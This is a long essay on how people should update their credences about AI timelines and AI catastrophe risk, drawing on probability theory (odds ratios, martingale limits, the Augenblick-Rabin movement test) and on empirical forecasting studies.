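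The reasoning uses the odds rule. Suppose an argument for a true claim has an 80% chance of convincing a particular reader. If an argument for a false claim also has an 80% chance, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the reader's credence. If the chance for a false claim is only 40%, the ratio is 2, and being convinced should double the reader's odds that the claim is true.

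Alexander could tell roughly how easily false arguments convinced him from the theories about the Flood. At most one of the four could be right, so at least three false ones had seemed proven to him. Someone who follows AI can try the same test with two well-argued cases that can't both be right, perhaps one for AGI by 2028 and one for AGI after 2045. If each seems correct when read alone, finding such a case convincing is only weak evidence that it's right.

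Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument was right, which goes further than the rule allows. Someone who already gave a claim a 20% chance for other reasons should stay at 20%, not drop to zero.

The ratio is likely to be close to 1 when readers know little about a subject, the author is much better at arguing than they are, and nothing will soon reveal who was right. Alexander says he is helpless mainly against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. The ratio moves away from 1 when readers can check the steps. For example, a computer checker will reject a false mathematical proof that might fool a beginner.

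Arguments about AI usually contain both kinds of claim. Researchers can rerun a benchmark, but it is much harder to check whether a future superintelligence would want to take control. A prediction that comes true is also evidence, even for readers who couldn't follow the reasoning behind it. Someone who finds every argument about AI equally persuasive can therefore still learn from Todd's finding that nearly everyone had predicted too little progress.

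Alexander thinks that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, acting on every good-sounding argument is a mistake. He defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, because by some estimates 50–90% of medical studies are wrong. Even very clever people disregard philosophical arguments they can't refute. He had never heard a coherent objection to the simulation argument, which suggests that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he had also never met anyone who fully accepted it and lived accordingly. However, if everyone behaved like this, society would never correct a mistaken consensus. Alexander is glad that some people can still be persuaded of strange ideas, although he thinks they are also more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists.

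### Who looks for the arguments

The filter affects who hears existing arguments, but Sempere worries mainly about which arguments people come up with in the first place. A small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time developing the case that AI is very dangerous, and he knows of no community that has put the same effort into the case against.

One of Sempere's colleagues at Samotsvety, a forecasting group, suggested that people who hear the case for AI risk and put the danger at one in a million usually go and work on something else. If asked, they give a quick objection, which the worried side can probably answer well. If they had to spend years on the question, their case might hold up much better. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Sempere compared it to the Middle Ages, when people put far more work into proving God's existence than into disproving it. He put the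 chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10% and thought that people who gave 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

In a long reply, Bensinger said he suspected that people had spent more effort arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort against it was shallower, because winning an office argument or writing an opinion piece takes less work than full-time research. He concedes quite a lot here, since Trammell's filter would produce shallow criticism.

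His point about diminishing returns is stronger. A tenfold difference in effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Suppose each year of work finds a tenth of the good arguments still undiscovered on one side. If the worried side has done ten years of work and the sceptics one, the worried side has found 65% of its arguments and the sceptics 10% of theirs. After 100 years of work against ten, the shares are nearly 100% and 65%. The worried side has still done ten times as much work, but its share is now only about 1.5 times the sceptics', down from 6.5 times.

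This calculation assumes a fixed stock of arguments. That seems reasonable for old questions, such as whether an intelligent machine must have humane goals, but less so for arguments about current models, many of which stay relevant for only a few months. The side with more full-time researchers will usually have its new arguments ready first.

They also disagreed about incentives. Sempere pointed out that MIRI employed Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. Bensinger replied that MIRI began with the goal of reaching AGI as quickly as possible and only later decided that AGI was frightening. It lost the support of its first big donor, Peter Thiel, as a result. He also thought the most important selection effect went the other way, because machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people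 who work on AI catastrophe and have reasons to say that their field is safe. MIRI's history is good evidence that money didn't produce its original change of mind, but we can learn less from it about who has chosen to work there since.

Bensinger also warned that when pessimists mostly give reasons for pessimism, readers may suspect them of hiding the reasons for hope, but when they give equal numbers of both, readers may doubt that they are really so pessimistic. Sempere's answer was to give weak or fuzzy arguments much less weight while still responding to experiments, proofs and very compelling arguments. That seems right, but neither Bensinger nor Sempere measured how much work each side had done, so it is unclear how much to discount the weak or fuzzy arguments.

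### Judging an argument by its critics

Raymond Arnold, replying to Noosphere89, proposed reading an argument's critics as a way to learn something about it without trusting one's own sense of what is convincing. For a while he had hesitated to fully accept the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. One of the things that changed his mind, over about four years, was finding that critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, didn't seem to understand or address the main points. He has since found some critics who address most of them. None has persuaded him that AI isn't extremely risky, but some have offered other perspectives on the problem that might change what people should do about it.

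Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism is some evidence for a claim but thought that we can still learn very little from arguments because of selection. People who leave after the filter's second round haven't heard the last three, so their criticism will miss important points whether or not the claim is true, and the person judging it has often stayed for all five.

Suppose a typical critic's reply has a 90% chance of being poor if the claim is true and a 75% chance if it is false. A poor reply then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises a credence of 20% only to 23%. Ten poor replies don't justify multiplying the odds by 1.2 ten times, because the critics may all have stopped reading at the same place. A good reply is much stronger evidence. The chance of getting one is 10% if the claim is true and 25% if it is false, so the ratio is 0.4 and the credence falls from 20% to 9%. On these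 numbers, a reader learns more by looking for the best critic than by collecting poor replies.

### Ways around the filter

The most direct solution would be to choose people at random and pay them to read the whole case, including the replies. If the reading took 40 hours at $50 an hour, 100 readers would cost $200,000, and the share who said they were persuaded would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came fairly close by having forecasters study the arguments at length, though it didn't choose them at random.

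Paying people to finish removes the filter but doesn't make them good judges. Randomly chosen readers may be as easy to fool about AI as Alexander was about ancient history. The organisers could check by also giving them equally polished cases, some correct and some wrong, on questions that experts have already settled. If the readers accepted 60% of the correct cases and 55% of the wrong ones, their verdict on AI would be very weak evidence. Noosphere89 adds that a few people may be far better than everyone else at some subjects. A small group with an extreme view could then be right for reasons that most readers can't follow, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a group whose agreement came only from the filter.

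Another option is to commission the strongest opposing case, which would address Sempere's complaint directly. It would take several capable people, willing to spend several years on a question that most sceptics find uninteresting. The result might also be just one more persuasive document, since a good advocate can make a false case sound convincing. The exercise would be most useful for finding facts and mistakes that both sides could check. This happened on a small scale after Open Philanthropy's contest prompted the 2043 forecast, when the exchange with Christiano that followed exposed mistakes on both sides.

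Deferring to other people takes much less effort, and most of us do it about most things. Alexander could defer to archaeologists because they were easy to identify and largely agreed with one another. Knowing whom to trust about AI risk is harder. The people who know the arguments best have been selected for finding them convincing, while many machine-learning researchers understand the systems but haven't studied the arguments. Some readers take the worried experts' figure and lower it. If this became common, experts would have a reason to exaggerate.

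Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejects this kind of deference. In a conversation that Bensinger's essay quotes, he says that however bad the situation is, many people will say it will be fine. Anyone who becomes more hopeful on hearing them could never notice that they were in serious danger. The AI researcher Aryeh Englander replied that someone can be nearly certain of disaster only if they are nearly certain that their own model is right. Englander argued that several informed people have models that imply much less risk, and any chance that they are right should lower the estimate.

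Yudkowsky is right that the mere existence of optimists has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence either way. He asked whether recruiting more and more optimists could make a badly designed flying machine fly. Englander accepted that random optimists shouldn't count, but said that the alternatives needed some kind of weighting. Englander's arithmetic is also right. If someone gives 80% to a model in which disaster has a 95% chance and 20% to a model in which it has a 10% chance, their overall estimate is 78%. To stay at 94% or above, they would have to be about 99% sure of the first model. The weight given to the alternatives should depend on what the critics know and how well they have predicted things, not on how many critics there are.

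Deference therefore works better for narrow questions, where experts have a track record. A reader can rely on METR for the length of the tasks that AI can complete and on Epoch AI for the falling cost of running models, without asking whether either organisation finds the case for catastrophe convincing. Nobody has a comparable record of judging whether a superintelligent AI would have the wrong goals, so a reader who defers on that question should keep a wide range of estimates in mind.

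## How to tell whether a belief is moving too much

People who follow the debate about AI closely change their minds often, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are right to. Judging a single change requires knowing what the person saw, what they had expected to see, and how strong the evidence was. But probability theory limits how much a credence should move over time, and these limits hold even if nobody agrees on how strong any piece of evidence was.

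### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

In the earlier example, someone gives a 20% chance to AI fully automating AI research before 2029, and is waiting to see whether a laboratory reports that its model has finished a month-long project. Of 100 possible worlds, 36 contain the report. The claim is true in 12 of those, so the report would raise the credence to 33.3%. The claim is true in 8 of the other 64, so without a report the credence would fall to 12.5%. Weighting each result by its probability gives 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%, the starting credence.

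This always happens. The worlds in which a claim A is true divide into those with the evidence E and those without it, so:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

The left side is the person's present credence, and the right side is their expected future credence, which is the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The same reasoning applies to evidence with many possible results and to any number of pieces of evidence in a row. Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried next year already has a reason to be more worried now.

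The rule assumes that the later credence will be sensible. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate at home.

### How likely a credence should be to double

In an essay on AI risk written soon after GPT-4 came out, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this rule to show that the chance of a credence growing to x times its present size should never be more than 1 in x. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, but also thinks it 60% likely that they will be at 20% in a few years. Even if they dropped to zero in every other case, their expected future credence would be 0.6 × 20% = 12%, which is more than their current 10%. So the chance of doubling can be at most 50%, and the chance of a tenfold rise at most 10%.

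The limit applies to doubts as well. A pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe has a doubt of 0.01%. A drop to 99% confidence would make that doubt a hundred times bigger, so the pessimist should give such a drop at most a 1% chance.

People with very low credences have the least room to move. In Carlsmith's example, a sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million should be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that takes them to 0.2%. Another sceptic might stay below one in a thousand until the case for AI risk appears in a leading scientific journal. If such a paper would take them above 1%, and they think there is a 10% chance of one in the next few years, that possibility alone should already put their credence above 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

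Carlsmith made a mistake of this kind himself. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of under 8% once such AI exists. But when he imagined facing machines that outclassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

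A bet shows what is wrong with this. Suppose someone predicts that they would put the risk at 20% if a frighteningly capable model came out, but would really put it at 50% on seeing one. They should be happy to promise now that, if the model appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe, since they expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them. When the model arrives, they have to sell for $30 something they value at $50. (Nobody could collect on this particular ticket, but the same mistake would cost real money on other questions.)

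The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* says its author's estimate rose from 3.38% in just over a year. That is roughly a fivefold increase, so the author should have started out giving at most a 19% chance to the estimate reaching 17.42%. Events with a 19% chance are common, so the rise alone doesn't show that the author made a mistake. It would be more suspicious if the author now expected another fivefold rise, which would take the estimate to about 90%.

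### When a credence can drift in a predictable direction

People can sometimes guess which way their next update will go and still be reasoning well. Yudkowsky once complained about watching others update slowly in directions he could easily predict, and said that a sane person's beliefs would wander at random. But the rule is only that the expected change should be zero, and a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall.

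Carlsmith gives an example about GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence in catastrophe is now 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. This credence will probably rise, but that doesn't justify raising it now, because the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

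Gregory Lewis argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is normal for a forecast to make many small moves in one direction and a rare large move in the other. This is clearest in questions with a deadline, such as whether a head of state will die before the end of the year. Each uneventful week leaves less time for a death, so a good forecaster's credence falls slightly almost every week, with a small chance of a huge jump. For the same reason, a credence in AGI by 2030 should normally fall during a year in which nothing much happens.

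Lewis thought questions without this deadline effect drift too. In early 2022, he would have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next poll will probably be good for him. In Lewis's example, good news would raise the credence to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must have a two-thirds chance.

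A person can even expect to become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. Carlsmith, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace, imagines a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One in ten such waterfalls is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. There is therefore an 80% chance that the people in the boat will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. But the rise should be modest, and if the people in the boat jump from 8% to 50% when they see no sign, they didn't believe their earlier numbers.

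Lewis also warned against feeling clever when other people's forecasts move toward one's own. Suppose the consensus correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%, and nine happen. On those nine, the consensus moves toward the overconfident forecaster, who looks far-sighted. Yet that forecaster has a worse Brier score, a standard measure of error in which lower is better. The forecaster gets 0.196 and the consensus gets 0.180, because the forecaster's extra error on the one miss is larger than the combined gains on the other nine. Drift can be a sign that people are updating too slowly, but they need a record of many questions to tell. If a forecaster's later forecasts on each question are too timid and the early ones aren't, they are probably updating too slowly.

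### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin give the most useful general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They argue that people who change their minds should be learning something, and that learning should, on average, make them more certain.

The test compares belief movement with the fall in uncertainty. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

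The proof takes one line of algebra. If the credence is now p and will next be q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

The person already knows p, and q must equal p on average, so the right side is zero on average. Adding up the steps gives the result for a longer period.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the credence falls to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the total movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case has a 50% chance, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, all of which is gone once both coins have landed.

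Now suppose someone's credence that AI will automate AI research by 2030 goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 70%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 70% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The person has moved a great deal and is barely more certain than at the start. Most of the excess comes from the fall from 80% to 40%, when they gave up a fairly confident view. Movement back toward 50% creates an excess, and movement away from it creates a shortfall. A move that starts at exactly 50% creates neither, so the test can't detect a mistake in it, and someone who went from 50% to 75% on every question would pass.

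One would expect beliefs to move too much in people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before it arrived. People who underreact, or who read new evidence as support for what they already think, usually move too little for the certainty they end up with.

### Why one path proves little

The equality holds on average, but one person's path on one question can differ a lot from the average. Starting from 50%, the expected movement before the answer is known is 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so the chance of a total above 5 is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin reduced this cut-off to 2.69 with one argument and to just under 2.07 with another, and their computer calculations suggest the true figure is about 1.31. The path in the table has a movement of 0.34, and it would take fifteen swings of 30 points to pass even the lowest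 of these cut-offs.

Carlsmith's limit gives a similar answer. The rise from 50% to 80% has at most a 62.5% chance. The fall from 80% to 40% triples the person's doubt, from 20% to 60%, so it has at most a 33% chance. The rise from 40% to 70% has at most a 57% chance. Multiplying these limits gives a perfectly rational person at most about a 12% chance of following a path like this.

A single path of credences can never show that someone moved too little. Suppose a politician will win unless they make a gaffe, and they have an even chance of getting through the campaign without one. If they make no gaffe, an observer's credence that they will win may rise from 50% to 100% in about fifty steps of one point each. The observer has done nothing wrong, even though the total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is only about 0.005.

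Even small swings are a problem if someone expects them to keep repeating, for example between 20% and 30%. If their beliefs are consistent, a rise from 20% to 30% has at most a two-thirds chance. A fall from 30% to 20% raises the probability that the claim is false from 70% to 80%, so it has at most a seven-eighths chance. One round trip therefore has at most a 7/12 chance, and ten have at most a (7/12)¹⁰ chance, or 0.46%. Anyone who says "I'll probably feel one of two ways about this, a few times a week, for the next year" has inconsistent beliefs.

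The movement test would hardly detect this person's swings. Each 10-point change adds only 0.01, so ten round trips add up to 0.20, not much more than the 0.16 of uncertainty the person started with. Counting swings works better here, provided the person chooses the two levels beforehand. Almost any long path looks improbable if someone picks out its exact shape afterwards.

Carlsmith reports that many people, including him, swing like this about AI risk. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument seems far too specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that this part changes from day to day. If so, the swings aren't really responses to news, and the average of several days' answers is probably a better guide to what the person believes than any single answer.

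### Why a moving year can't be tested

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are usually given as a year, which can move by any amount. A probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, so a change of 30 points is large in absolute terms. Whether a change of three years is large depends on how wide a range of dates the forecaster considers possible. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for any sequence of changes in an expected value, there is some situation in which a rational person would be very likely to produce it. For example, an estimate that keeps going from 0.01 to 0.99 and back looks erratic if the answer must be 0 or 1, but not if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

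A version of the test works for expected values, but it requires the forecaster's variance, a measure of how spread out their distribution is. The expected movement then equals the expected fall in the variance. Most people who publish a predicted year don't publish a variance. A median is harder to test, because even a perfect reasoner's median needn't equal its expected future value. So the swings in the Metaculus median, though they cover several years, can't by themselves show that its forecasters overreacted.

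The remedy is to record a credence for a fixed date. Suppose a forecaster's median moves from 2030 to 2033 and back to 2031, while their credence in AGI by the end of 2030 goes from 50% to 35% to 45%. The movement is 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325, which is small compared with the 0.25 that someone starting at 50% should expect before the question is settled.

### What a long record can show

The test is much stronger when applied to many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made on about 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be a fairly stable habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as their fall in uncertainty justified, once the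 researchers removed very short-term fluctuations, and a baseball-forecasting algorithm moved slightly too little.

As a rule of thumb, they recommend using the main version of the test only on records with a total movement of at least 3. Someone who starts at 50% on each question needs about twelve settled questions to reach that. Twelve questions about AI may not be enough, though, because the test also requires reasonably independent cases. If one surprising model moves all twelve credences on the same day, the record is closer to one case than twelve.

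### Kwa's case for frequent updates

The same mathematics implies that a healthy credence may move quite often. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, imagines a credence in catastrophe that starts at 50% and goes up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the movement, and the total should average 0.25, so this takes 2,500 steps on average, or nearly five a week if spread over ten years.

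The expected number of changes depends on where the credence starts and how large each change is:

| Starting credence | Changes of 1 point | Changes of 5 points | Changes of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 10% | 900 | 36 | 9 |

Kwa doesn't expect five changes a week in practice, because much of the movement will come from a few large events. He thinks an ideal market price for AI catastrophe would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. He compares this to the stock market, where weekly moves of 1% are common and moves of 10% happen only a couple of times a decade.

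In a reply, a reader called Lawrence showed that the expected number of large updates depends heavily on how evidence arrives. If there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years and with no warning, the credence falls by about a tenth of a percentage point each week that passes safely. The expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point is only 0.5, because the only such week would be the week of the catastrophe itself. Lawrence and the person he was replying to agreed that both models are mathematically sound, but that sufficiently smart people would almost always get some warning. They also agreed that nobody should try to make one-point updates every week, since it is better to think about the problem than about the number of updates.

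Another reader applied Kwa's arithmetic to their own record. Their credence had been moving by 5 points every one to three weeks, or 17 to 52 times a year. If it started at 50% and settled within ten years, they should have expected about ten such moves a year. The reader concluded that they were updating too much, and attributed this mainly to thinking about the arguments, not to new events. The rule covers this kind of movement too, because people should expect the effects of further thought to average out. But nobody has thought through every argument they know, so some such movement is unavoidable.

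### Forecasters who take small steps

*Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, is the largest study of how people update on real events. They analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on 481 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament that began in 2011. Half the questions lasted less than 81 days. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and updated on at least ten questions. The researchers measured people's updating habits on one half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions couldn't create a link between habits and accuracy.

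People who made small, frequent updates were the most accurate. Their average Brier score was 0.29, against 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent updates. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. The average forecaster made one forecast and one update per question, and moved by 20 points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. Kwa had heard that superforecasters update much more often and in smaller steps, by one or two points a week.

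Small updates were mostly a sign of an accurate first forecast, since people who started close to right had less to correct. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecast, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, even though it took some effort.

The tournament's organisers also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants about an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several sources. The training didn't include advice to make small updates, but trained forecasters made updates 12% smaller than untrained forecasters did, and they were more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller updates account for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a plausible range of 9% to 55%. The random assignment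 shows that training caused both changes. It doesn't prove that smaller updates improved accuracy, because a better first forecast would also lead to both.

The researchers tested whether people should update less by recalculating the real forecasts with every update made smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made the forecasts 0.3% better. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones. So the study doesn't support reacting less to news.

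This can be true despite the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same tournament, and that Atanasov and colleagues also found for everyone except those who took small steps. Someone who half-forgets the old evidence whenever new evidence arrives will move too much and still finish too close to 50%. Making all their updates larger would improve their last forecast a little, but remembering the old evidence would help more.

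### Weak and strong evidence

Laboratory experiments explain more about when people change their beliefs too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades by the same margin. The participants knew the exact numbers, saw one card from the chosen deck and said how likely each deck was. For example, if diamonds made up 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck, seeing a diamond should have raised their estimate for green from 50% to 55%.

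The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, from cards that were almost worthless to cards that should have moved people to 95%. Participants moved too far when the right answer was below about 64% and not far enough when it was above. A card at the crossover has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. People treated the weakest cards as twice as strong as they were. Earlier experiments had found mainly underreaction, but hardly any had used evidence weak enough to show overreaction.

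The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, which we can use to estimate the size of the errors. Someone following the curve would treat a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16. Ten independent pieces of such evidence should move a person from 20% to 39%, but this person would reach 52%. They would treat a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 as about 7.6, and move from 20% to 65% instead of 83%. The calculation for ten pieces of evidence may overstate the problem, because participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards.

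In another part of the experiment, participants could pay to see up to three cards. They bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. People who check for AI news several times a day but never read a long technical report may be making the same mistake. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test, and those who had already done more rounds, made smaller errors in both directions.

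The pattern also appears when people have real money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 sporting events, and to more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Early news is usually weak evidence about the final result, yet early on, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In the last two weeks before an option expired, movement was equal to or less than the fall in uncertainty. Sports betting showed the same broad pattern, with hockey as a partial exception. Prices also reflect how much risk traders will accept, so they are an imperfect record of beliefs. The journal version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), adds a more realistic experiment and finds the same pattern.

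### Details that carry no information

People react even to news that has no bearing on a question. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, ran a laboratory experiment with 379 people in Siena, Italy. Some participants had to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They knew that in each of ten rounds there was a 45% chance of a clue against the real thief, a 30% chance of a clue against the other suspect, and a 25% chance of a detail that pointed to neither. A clue against a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and an irrelevant detail had a ratio of 1.

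A second group read the same story with the message that there was no new clue in place of each irrelevant detail. A third group worked on the same problem using coloured balls from an urn, where a white ball gave no information.

People changed their credence 76% of the time after an irrelevant detail in the story, compared with 64% for white balls and 62% for the message. The changes after an irrelevant detail were also nearly three times as far from the correct answer as those after the message, a larger difference than the one between the rates. People mostly moved back toward 50%, even if they had built up strong evidence against one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues classified 45% of the participants who saw irrelevant details as people who otherwise updated sensibly but tended to reset in this way, compared with 11% of those who saw the message.

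A simulation based on these results suggests that the habit makes people slower to reach a confident conclusion. A person who waits until they are 90% sure of either suspect would typically need 41 rounds with irrelevant details and 29 with the message. To be 95% sure, they would need 78 and 45. A long article about an AI company might contain two relevant facts and a lot of irrelevant description of the office and the chief executive. If readers respond as these participants did, the description won't favour either side, but it will move their beliefs back toward 50%, as if they had forgotten some of what they knew. The movement test is good at detecting this error because it measures that movement.

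### When a large change is right

A large update is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who is 99% sure which candidate won an election, and then reads in a reliable newspaper that the other one won, should change their mind almost completely. But they should expect this to happen in only about one in a hundred such cases.

Evidence about AI is sometimes strong enough to justify a large change in belief. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance to AI automating AI research before 2029. They thought AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by late 2026 if that forecast was right, and a 2% chance if it was wrong. When AI solved one, the likelihood ratio was 15, so their credence should have risen from 20% to 79%. Someone who thought mathematics reveals little about AI research would have been right to move much less, so a critic can't judge either person by the size of the change alone.

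The card experiment suggests that people are likely to change their beliefs too little at these moments. A reader who has learned to distrust big changes would probably change theirs even less.

Carlsmith adds that an old estimate may have been bad. Many estimates of AI risk are quick guesses, made without working out what future evidence to expect. If someone said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right, he advises them to "just say oops" rather than settle on 1% to look consistent.

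### From three-month questions to AI

It is unclear how far the tournament results apply to transformative AI. Most tournament questions were settled within a few months, so forecasters could learn from their scores how much to change their forecasts, but forecasters of transformative AI can't learn this way. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that people who update in small steps may not be more accurate where large shifts are common. They give the example of drug trials, where the public sees a few highly informative results and very little in between. AI produces a constant stream of minor news and occasionally a result that should change many people's minds.

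There are several reasons to expect people to overreact to the stream of minor news about AI. Betting and options prices moved too much when the outcome was a long way from being settled, as questions about AGI are. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging what was already true but overreacted when revising forecasts of what would happen, and a timeline is a forecast. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction in complex situations, such as the development of AGI. But nobody in these studies was forecasting AI, and the option traders had far more practice than most people who write about timelines.

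The best evidence would be a record of many people's credences on AI questions that have fixed dates, kept until the questions are settled. Benchmark results and product releases are good subjects because they settle within a year or two. But a person who changes their credences sensibly on benchmarks might still overreact to evidence about the end of the world.

Carlsmith's limit gives a quicker check that needs no record. People can estimate the chance that their credence will be at least twice as high a year from now. If that chance is more than 50%, and they trust their later judgement, their present credence is too low.

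## What rapid belief change costs and how to limit it

Changing one's mind can do harm even when the change follows the rules of probability. People may abandon work they should have finished, groups may change their views more than their evidence justifies, and individuals may become frightened or make hasty decisions. Arithmetic explains how the first two harms can happen, but there is little documentation of how often they do. The evidence for the third consists of personal accounts.

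### Projects that never get finished

A hypothetical researcher is choosing between a two-year project, building safety tests for current AI models, and a ten-year one, founding a new research field. In January 2025, when forecasts are getting shorter, she starts the two-year project. By October forecasts are getting longer, so she switches to the ten-year one. In February 2026 they shorten again and she returns to safety tests, but her old ones are for models that hardly anyone still uses, so she starts again. By December 2026 she has worked for 23 months, in stretches of nine, four and ten, and has finished nothing. If getting started takes three months each time, she has spent nine of those months getting started. If she had ignored the changes in forecasts, she would be a month from finishing the first project.

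A change in a forecast often doesn't change which project is better, even though each switch may have seemed sensible at the time. Suppose the ten-year project is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it is done, and her probability of that swings between 50% and 65%. The project's expected value then swings between 50% and 35% of what it would be worth if she finished it. Assume for simplicity that the short-term work has a fixed value. If that value is above 50% of the long project's full value, she should do short-term work throughout, and if it is below 35%, she should stick with the long project. Switching can only make sense between those figures, where the two options are so close in value that the time lost by starting again could easily outweigh the gain.

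Nobody seems to have counted the projects that people abandoned, or never began, because of a forecast about AI. The best first-hand account is in Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines for Forethought. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close for the book to matter. There was time, and many people working on the biggest risks have told him that the book inspired them. He then thought it was too late to write another, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight. His experience shows how a short timeline can discourage a project, but it doesn't show that frequent changes of mind cause people to abandon projects.

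### When forecasters move together

METR's report on Anthropic came out on November 5, 2026, and prominent forecasters responded within days. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz wrote on November 9 that it had moved many people toward shorter timelines, and Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast the next day. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described a strong update in the same direction on November 18.

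These forecasters also talk to one another. Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. She thanked Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their methods. Talking to one another probably caught some mistakes, but it means readers didn't get four independent judgements. Readers also couldn't check much of what the four had in common, because METR had to leave out most of its best evidence.

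A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors on average, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, then their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation among forecasters is 0.2, four of them are worth 2.5 independent ones. If it is 0.8, four are worth about 1.2, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Nobody knows the real correlation among people who forecast AI.

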